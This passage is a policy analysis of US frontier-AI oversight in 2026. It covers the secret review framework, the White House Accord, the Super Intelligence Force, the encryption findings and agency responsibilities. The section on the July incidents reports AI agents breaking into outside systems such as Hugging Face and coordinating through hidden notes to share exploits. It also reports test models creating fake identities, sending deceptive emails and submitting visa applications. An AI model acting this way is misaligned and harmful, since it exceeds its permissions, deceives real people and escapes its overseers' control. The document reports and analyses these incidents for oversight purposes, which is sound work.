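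The government gave fuller reasons only after a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It soon received 132 pages of records, but Marcus stressed how little they disclosed (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

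The government now relies partly on an exemption for classified information, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later or only parts of it are classified. The government also cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and invokes legal privileges, including one for internal deliberation. That privilege normally protects advice given before a decision, so it applies more readily to a draft than to a finished policy.

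The index of withheld records is informative even without the records. It lists:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority for the framework;
- 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

The correspondence runs from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework and continued for at least six weeks afterwards. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, a more specific reason for secrecy than any it has given for withholding the framework.

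The index does not identify the models. Four are publicly known to have undergone some form of government review: Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its model. All four reviews began before the framework was complete, so they are weak evidence of how it works in practice.

The White House had not published any of the framework by early November. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, was still asking in October which models it covered and who had access to it.

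### Objections to the secrecy

People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review whose terms they could not read. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from both left and right wanted the text published. The largest developers had helped revise the rules, which smaller ones had to guess at.

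Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer, who had criticised Biden's reporting requirement as overreach, predicted that Trump's "de facto licensing regime" would prove more arbitrary and burdensome. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public and had co-sponsored a bill to bring that about.

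Allied governments did not complain publicly. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and it could lose such access if the framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments.

People also disagreed about the exclusion of open models. Nolan found that some thought it would help developers trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is probably right, because a Chinese developer has little reason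 to seek the US government's approval.

The framework leaves out American open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested the reason was that the administration feared domination by a few closed developers more than it feared Chinese competition. The government therefore gives up its review where it would be most useful, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch Fable off within hours because users reached it through servers.

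### The July incidents and the gap in reporting

In July OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks. According to Nolan's summary of their account, the agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository, then used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work.

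Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems three times. In early August Meta reported a similar case, in which a testing contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly given Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access. Irregular said the Meta and Anthropic incidents involved the same type of faulty test set-up. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected them to the internet and turned off key safeguards, so its count is a poor guide to how released versions behave.

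These incidents happened during testing, and several involved models that the public could not yet use. If companies submit only nearly finished versions, the government's review will come too late to prevent accidents earlier in development. OpenAI's agents had begun coordinating more than two months before the company confirmed the break-in.

The framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to sources in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The framework may still require companies to tell the government privately. Anthropic had promised in June to report malicious activity involving its models.

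No federal statute defines an AI incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or assigns responsibility for investigating it. Axios reported that state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. An American developer could therefore have to report an incident to European officials but not to the US federal government.

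When Axios asked about the omission, a White House official said only that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing. That autumn NIST's testing centre published recommended practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. These practices are voluntary, like the centre's other guidance.

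## The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump met senior executives from six AI companies at the White House. That day, an executive order changed the federal government's word for AI, and the companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) to supervise their own work. Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), to coordinate federal policy.

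### What led to the meeting

In early August officials had told the largest developers that the government would review new models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they wanted to be sure nobody could use a model to make biological weapons, or to break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Executive Order 14409 defines covered frontier models by their cyber abilities alone, so officials apparently meant to review biological risks even though the order did not require it.

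Several accidents also happened during model testing that summer. On 26 August OpenAI said it could have acted sooner to stop its models from breaking into Hugging Face. According to a later article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), such breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. The article also described a letter whose signatories expected people to use AI for more frequent and complicated cyber attacks in the coming months, but said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

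The Accord used none of the existing laws that Trump had said in September could rein in threats from AI.

### The order that renamed AI

The White House (2026) published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it cannot change the wording of a statute.

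Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order.

The order left the legal definition unchanged, so SI covers everything the U.S. Code already defines as AI, including an agency's spam filter. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" only for a system that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. A reader of a federal document on SI therefore has to work out from the context whether it concerns such a system, a current chatbot or a program that sorts forms.

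Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. A proposal from him would not change the law by itself, because only Congress can amend the U.S. Code.

A new definition would matter much more than a new name. If Congress changed only the name, the law would cover the same systems as before. If it limited the definition to very capable systems, it would create the narrower legal category that frontier oversight has lacked. But unless Congress kept the old definition for existing laws that rely on it, those laws might stop covering ordinary software, including programs that help decide who gets a benefit or a job.

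Agencies were using the new term by December. The NSA and two other federal bodies referred to "American SI companies" in a statement on 2 December, which The Rupture Brief quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

### Who signed the Accord

The Accord and the order are separate documents, as Compton (2026) reported on the day in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. They are easy to confuse because Trump signed both, and Stanciuc posted the pages with the executives' signatures online under the order's title. Legally, the order binds federal agencies, while the Accord is a voluntary agreement with companies.

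Six executives signed alongside Trump:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia

All of their companies except xAI had also signed Biden's voluntary commitments. Eleven other signatories of those commitments, including Amazon and Microsoft, were not among the six. Microsoft's absence is more surprising than Amazon's because Microsoft was one of the five developers that had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Meta was not one of those five, so the Accord was a bigger step for Meta than for most of the others.

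### What the companies promised

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, likewise describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Accord also provides for continuing work on standards and leaves open a later change in the law. Its main provisions are:

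1. **Internal controls.** These are the rules and safeguards a company builds into its everyday work, such as limits on who can run an unreleased model.
2. **Internal review teams.** Staff inside the company check whether the controls work.
3. **External auditors.** People from outside the company examine its controls and its own reviews of them.
4. **An independent committee.** This provides oversight at board level, above the managers who run the projects.
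5. **Regular meetings on standards.** The companies are to keep discussing what good practice requires.
6. **Possible codification.** The government may later turn the arrangements into binding rules.

The first four resemble the system that American law requires for the accounts of listed companies. Managers maintain financial controls, outside auditors examine the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditors. The system works partly because detailed accounting standards make clear to everyone involved what the accounts should show. Regulators can punish an auditor who ignores those standards, and investors can sue over false accounts.

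AI safety has no equally settled standards. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rule on monitoring AI agents, but may have no agreed basis for deciding whether the rule was strict enough. The meetings on standards may therefore be the most important part of the Accord. If they produce precise requirements, auditors can measure companies against them. Otherwise, a company could pass its audit by following its own lax rules.

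The Hugging Face incident shows how the layers could help. A good internal control would have flagged the notes that OpenAI's agents left each other. If it had failed, an internal review team that planted similar notes as a test might have discovered the failure, and an external auditor could have asked for the test results. The committee could then have insisted on a fix before the agents ran again. But each step depends on someone thinking to look for agents cooperating in this way.

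Regular meetings between competitors also carry some legal risk. Companies can usually develop safety standards together, but an agreement to delay products or limit output could violate antitrust law. A White House pledge gives them no antitrust defence, unlike a formal agreement under the Defense Production Act.

### Whether the Accord is binding

Trump called the agreement voluntary and said it would effectively let the industry police itself, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A Newsweek commentary, as summarised by the news aggregator Newsroom America, questioned the idea of a "morally binding" accord and argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI.

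Trump's signature does not make the companies' promises enforceable. As with the 2023 commitments, the main legal risk is a consumer protection case from the Federal Trade Commission, so a company that said little in public about its audits would face less of that risk.

Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the arrangements legal force. There are three plausible ways to do this. Congress could pass a law requiring audits, which would be the most durable option. An agency could write a rule if it found a statute that covered the subject, but it would then have to defend its interpretation of the statute in court. Or the government could require audits from companies that sell it AI, much as Trump's 2025 order on ideological bias required neutrality. This would be quick, but it would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

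The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 already included audits, which gave Congress a possible starting point. The companies have agreed to external audits, so it is harder for them to argue that audits are impractical, but they could still object to government control over who audits them or what happens after a bad result.

### How it compares with the promises of 2023

The 2023 commitments dealt mainly with what companies would do to their models, whereas the Accord deals with how companies check their own work.

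| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| Main promises | Test models for listed dangers, protect weights, label AI-generated media, publish reports | Maintain controls and have several groups check them |
| Outsiders' role | Help test models and report weaknesses | Audit the company |
| Board-level oversight | Not among the eight promises | An independent committee |
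| Legal force | None beyond consumer law | Voluntary |
| Expected successor | Regulations on much the same issues | Possible codification |

The Accord addresses one of the main complaints about the earlier agreement, that nobody had said who would audit the companies. It could also help fill the gap Wang and colleagues found in public evidence on how companies protect model weights. An auditor with access to a company could check its defences, then publish a conclusion without revealing how they work.

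The 2023 promises were more specific about dangers than the Accord. They named biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves, so a reader could ask whether a company had tested for each. The Accord's "internal controls" could cover all of these or only some. The Accord did not cancel the earlier commitments, and an auditor could sensibly use them as a checklist for the five companies that signed both.

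### The case for and against self-policing

Open Magazine reported that Zuckerberg defended the Accord at the White House as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, pointing to the several layers of audits and controls. There is a reasonable practical argument for starting this way, since the companies know their systems far better than any agency does and can hire reviewers without waiting for Congress. They also control what happens during training, which the government's review of nearly finished models largely does not cover.

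Basu (2026) was much less impressed. His Axios article, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the Accord mainly gave the companies political approval to keep going.

The two views are compatible up to a point, since a company can audit itself seriously while moving as fast as it can. They may conflict when an auditor finds a fault that would take months to fix and a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides whether to delay, and it would lose money by waiting. An independent committee might insist on delay, but only if it has the authority to overrule management and its members are willing to do so.

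The public confidence Zuckerberg wants also depends on what the public gets to see. Customers and legislators cannot judge an audit whose results go only to the company's board. Keeping some findings secret is justified, for instance when a report describes a way to steal a model. The auditor's name, the questions the audit examined and whether the company passed are much less sensitive.

### The Super Intelligence Force

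Trump announced the SIF in a social media post on Sunday 4 October. He said it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in Super Intelligence, and would "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". It would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. ABC News names three other members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

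| Member | Post | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Political authority across the administration |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | His department helped design the testing framework and leads the cybersecurity clearinghouse |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | His agency enforces consumer and antitrust law |
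| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Military technology |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Federal hiring |

Trump's social media post announcing the SIF could not give it power over companies. The tasks he listed were coordination and consultation, neither of which needs a statute. To compel a company to do something, a member of the SIF or another official would have to use a power that Congress has already granted. Ferguson's membership is notable because his agency is the one that could pursue a company for breaking a public promise under the Accord, and he now sits on a body that reports to the president who signed the Accord.

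The coordinating role could still be useful. In the previous six months, the Commerce Department had suspended two models that the government had reportedly approved, and officials had disagreed over which agency should do the testing. A task force with direct access to the president could settle such disputes before companies received conflicting instructions, but it might only add another office for developers to deal with.

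Clayton was an unusual choice of leader. His main job is to oversee intelligence agencies, but he would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A supporter quoted in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) called him "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". During Trump's first term, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company disclosures and audits, and that experience suits the Accord's approach well. But an intelligence chief is used to keeping information secret, and many earlier complaints about the testing framework were about secrecy.

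VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced Trump's choice. This is an inference, but the timing fits, because officials and the leading companies had been discussing a serious problem with encryption since the summer.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and much of the rest of the internet with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break it. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

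The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use (PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)). The agency urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computer attacks. VandeHei says the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

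The government's message was confusing. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They do not strictly contradict each other, since a flaw can be serious before anyone can exploit it widely, but a bank deciding how quickly to replace its systems would have wanted a clearer answer.

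VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

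The companies neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also rescheduled their own systems' move to post-quantum cryptography, previously several years away, for the first half of 2027.

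The case for a pause is stronger for building usable attacks than for finding out whether a weakness exists. If another country's researchers can find the weaknesses independently, an American pause mostly delays defenders. But once a company has developed a working attack, a thief could steal and use it without repeating the research.

The episode is also an early example of the companies policing themselves, though they did not present it as an action under the Accord. Their discussions with the government began before they signed the Accord, and the joint statement does not mention the agreement. The statement describes the kind of internal controls that the Accord calls for, but does not specify whether an external auditor or an independent committee had checked them.

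The White House circulated the companies' statement with one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements as a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The denial does not entirely settle the matter, because an agency could ask for a halt to one narrow line of research and still believe it was not slowing AI as a whole. It would not need legal power to ask, although companies that remembered the export controls on Fable and Mythos might hesitate to refuse.

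VandeHei also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, "like a secret regulatory regime". He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but does not name them. The June controls on Anthropic's models and the limited first release of GPT-5.6 make the claim believable. If he is right about the other cases, the review is less voluntary in practice than under the terms of Executive Order 14409. He nevertheless calls the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

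## Which agencies are responsible for frontier systems in December 2026

By December 2026, nine federal bodies helped oversee frontier models. Eight depended on developers' cooperation. The ninth, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs export controls, the only legal power the government is known to have used to take a released model off the market.

No single published document divides the work among the nine agencies. Executive Order 14409 assigns the review of models' cyber abilities, the Commerce Secretary's instructions set out what else CAISSI should test, and NSPM-11 covers the military and intelligence agencies. The Super Intelligence Force (SIF), Trump's task force on AI, is supposed to coordinate the agencies.

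### Who does what

| Body | Task | Legal basis | What it can see | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, within NIST | Tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks; writes voluntary guidance | Commerce Secretary's instructions; agreements with developers | Models that five developers share, often with safeguards reduced | None |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered"; helps design classified cyber tests | EO 14409; NSPM-11 | Models that developers offer; its own intelligence | None under either document |
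| CISA | Helps design the tests and the review; defends civilian networks | EO 14409; federal cybersecurity law | Models offered for review; software flaws | None, though its directives bind civilian agencies |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the review; leads the cybersecurity clearinghouse | EO 14409 | Software flaws that companies and agencies report | None under the order |
| ONCD | Coordinates cyber policy; advises on which models are covered | A 2021 statute; EO 14409 | Letters to developers about trusted partners | None |
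| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president; its director advises on which models are covered | A 1976 statute; EO 14409 | What other agencies pass on | None |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Supply nuclear expertise; help companies secure data centres | NSPM-11; nuclear weapons law | Nuclear secrets; models only if someone shares them | None under NSPM-11 |
| BIS | Controls exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Licence applications; what other agencies pass on | Can demand a licence for exports, though lawyers doubt this covers online use |
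| SIF | Coordinates federal policy | The president's announcement; a charter | What its members and the companies report | None of its own |

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the classified cyber tests jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, naming the Treasury first. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless lists the NSA as the lead agency for them. That may be more realistic, since the NSA's director decides which models are covered, but the order doesn't specify who runs the tests day to day.

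BIS, the only bureau that can force a model off the market, kept that power under the order, whose general provisions preserve any authority that the law already gives an agency. But BIS does not seem to test models itself, and its head has described such work as CAISI's responsibility, so it has to rely on others to tell it when to use that power.

The Energy Department has a smaller documented role than it had under Biden, who told it in a 2024 memorandum to test models for nuclear risks. The published text of NSPM-11 omits that instruction. The Congressional Research Service says that, under NSPM-11, the department is to work with the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help companies protect data centres and AI technology. That help could include joint testing. The department also shares its expertise with CAISSI through the TRAINS Taskforce.

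The White House followed a 2014 cybersecurity statute in assigning responsibility for AI on the government's own national security systems. The Defense Secretary is responsible for his department's systems, and the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for the intelligence agencies' systems.

The SIF has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027, so the present division of work may not last long.

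The SIF also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. The report will deal with critical infrastructure and cybersecurity; with biological risks and technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses; and with "model control and accountability", which the cyber review under Executive Order 14409 does not cover. According to the White House, attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

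Stephen Miller has replaced Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff. Wiles had directed the agencies' work on AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. On 19 November, news broke that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was leaving too. Two White House officials told Axios that Miller had pushed him out, and one of them said Cairncross lacked strong cyber credentials. Two other sources called the departure amicable (Hanson 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*).

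The acting National Cyber Director is Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*. A permanent director needs Senate confirmation, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January. The posts of National Cyber Director and chief of staff both changed hands between early October and late November. This matters for testing because the order has agencies consult the chief of staff through the director.

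### One model's route to release

Suppose a developer that already has an agreement with CAISSI finishes training a closed model in January 2027. The model is unusually good at hacking and chemistry. The developer wants to release it first to some banks and power companies, then to the public a few weeks later.

| Step | Documented | Known only from press reports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer offers access | It can ask the government whether the model is covered, and can give CAISSI a copy under their agreement | The government wants a version as close to public release as possible | Which office to approach; whether one copy serves both purposes |
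| 2. Agencies test the model | The cyber benchmarks are classified; CAISSI can also test for other dangers | CAISSI has a role in the framework; the model sits in high-security storage | What the benchmarks measure; who runs them |
| 3. The NSA's director decides whether it is covered | The director consults ONCD, the science adviser and CISA | The framework refers to state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks | The threshold; how long a decision takes; whether the developer can contest it |
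| 4. The government reviews it | Access lasts up to 30 days | Limits on employees' access, though whose employees is unclear | What happens if testers find a serious danger |
| 5. Trusted partners receive it | The developer and the government choose them together; ONCD holds 28 messages about approvals | None | The criteria; most of the names |
| 6. The public receives it | The developer decides; Commerce has used export controls to intervene | The NSA occasionally slows a release | Which releases, and on what grounds |
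| 7. The model is in use | CAISSI's agreements allow more tests | The SIF plans a system for reporting incidents | Whether anyone tests the model again, and how often |

Only press reports describe CAISI's part in the framework. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the centre plays a role, but the order names its parent, NIST, and not the centre itself. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose how it would measure models or when companies would start using the framework.

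The hypothetical model's hacking ability could make it a covered model, but its knowledge of chemistry could not, because the order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities. If CAISSI found that the model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it would tell the developer, who could fix the problem or release the model anyway.

If the NSA found on the 25th day of the review that the model could break into well-defended networks, the order would not let agencies extend the 30 days, but officials could ask the developer for more time. A developer that remembered what happened to Anthropic in June would probably agree.

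If a developer refused, Commerce could send it a licence requirement like the one it sent Anthropic. But export controls restrict access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched its models off for everyone only because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A developer that could check might keep supplying Americans. The government's strongest tool therefore depends partly on a technical limitation that companies could remove.

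A developer that refused to take part at all would avoid some intrusion. The Congressional Research Service expects the review to bring closer security cooperation but also more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. A developer that refused would also lose its say, through the framework, in which partners get early access.

### Whether anyone monitors models after release

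No federal agency is publicly known to monitor released frontier models continuously. A test before release shows how one version of a model behaved under particular conditions. Monitoring would track how the model behaves once millions of people are using it, including after it is updated or someone finds a new jailbreak.

On paper, CAISI's agreements come closest to ongoing oversight of deployed models. They allow assessments both before and after release, MeriTalk reported in May. But these assessments test the model and don't monitor how people use it, and no public rule requires CAISI to reassess a model or sets how often it should.

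Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the cyber benchmarks. This should keep the tests current, but it does not require anyone to repeat them on models already in use. The Treasury's clearinghouse, which collects reports of software flaws, might notice a sudden rise in attacks, but it would not necessarily know which model, if any, had helped the attackers.

The SIF has the most ambitious plan. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan. The SIF's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

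The SIF has no power to carry out that threat itself, and the system would include only problems that companies had noticed themselves. The system could still be a large improvement, because no federal statute requires developers to report AI incidents.

The administration has not said how it will handle the separate job of monitoring the Accord, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the Accord, but Cairncross left about five weeks after it was announced.

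For now, the companies do most of the monitoring themselves. They run the servers for closed models, so they can look for misuse in a way that no agency can without their help. Nobody can do this for an open model once people have downloaded it.

### CAISSI's budget, leaders and partners

CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, ABC News reports. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that budget would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The comparison with Britain exaggerates the gap in government spending, because the NSA and the Energy Department pay for their own work on AI. But neither has CAISSI's agreements with five developers or its job of testing for biological and chemical risks.

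OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may think that good tests are useful, and it may also prefer a centre with no power over it to the alternatives.

The White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The director of NIST has been acting head since then, while also running an institute whose work goes far beyond AI. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

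An acting head can sign agreements and approve tests, but a part-time one has a harder time fighting for staff or resisting pressure over a finding, particularly after two directors left within four months.

CAISSI makes up for some of its small size by working with outside organizations. In February 2025, when it was still AISI, it agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. The first result, a benchmark called DualChem, came out 20 months later, on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Several generations of models were released and replaced in that time.

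DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, but these questions could come from a legitimate chemist or from someone making a weapon, because the same process can produce material for either purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 per cent of the time.

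The more useful result was that the researchers found no sign that models refused more often when a question's risk was high and its benefit low, as they had expected models to do. Models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use and answered it anyway. That alone isn't a failure, since many people who ask such questions have good reasons. A developer could act on the result by training its model to weigh risk against benefit.

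Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry as the subject. He also said Scale had kept the questions away from models, because models do misleadingly well on tests they have already seen. But independent researchers can't fully check a test whose questions they can't read. Scale also sells evaluation services to private customers, so CAISSI needs to be sure that none of them gets an advantage from the company's government work.

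NIST does some evaluation work under another name, the AI Technology Evaluation. It launched this platform in July to grade models' performance in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

### The reported move to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to a senior Commerce official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

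The Associated Press gave a less specific account in November, citing two former government officials who said CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one describes three people moving to new jobs, while the AP's describes staff staying where they are and answering to someone else. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

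Nothing had formally changed. CAISSI was still part of NIST, and its agreements with developers were still in force. An informal arrangement gives the White House no new legal power over the centre, but could let it decide which models CAISSI tests first and who hears about the results. One of the two men named as CAISSI's new supervisors has now left, and it is not publicly known whether Davies has taken over his role.

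The public no longer gets any account of how unreleased American models perform, but CAISI has continued to publish other research. It assessed Chinese models publicly during the summer, and released its guidance on handling incidents and the benchmark with Scale in the autumn. The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too strong.

### Where testing belongs

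Opponents of the move worry about political influence, and told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy on such powerful institutions. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car testing, in which federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national safety standards. CAISSI also runs tests, but its standards are voluntary and it keeps many of its results private.

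Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues for civilian control because NIST and the testing centre do public-facing work meant to benefit society, whereas the NSA would get early, privileged access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people. The privacy argument seems weaker, since access to a model does not include access to its training data, and the NSA could use most of these models after release anyway. The loss of published science is more serious, because outsiders can find mistakes only in work they can read.

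Supporters of a larger White House role say it would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their case is stronger since June, when Commerce suspended a model that the government had reportedly approved. More direct access to the president might prevent such confusion. Expertise is another consideration, since the NSA knows how foreign hackers work and the Energy Department holds the secrets needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

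CAISI doesn't have to leave NIST to use other agencies' expertise, because its agreements already let their staff join its tests, including in classified settings. Congress would have to provide the money wherever the centre sat. Presidential attention depends on who works in the White House, as the departures of Wiles and Cairncross showed.

The argument from independence also has a weakness, because CAISSI has never had much formal independence to lose. No statute created it or protects its director. It answers to a cabinet secretary who rewrote its mission in 2025 and controls exports of the models it tests, and the White House removed Burns while the centre reported only to Commerce. Keeping it at NIST would preserve a scientific culture and a habit of publishing, but making it truly independent would take a law.

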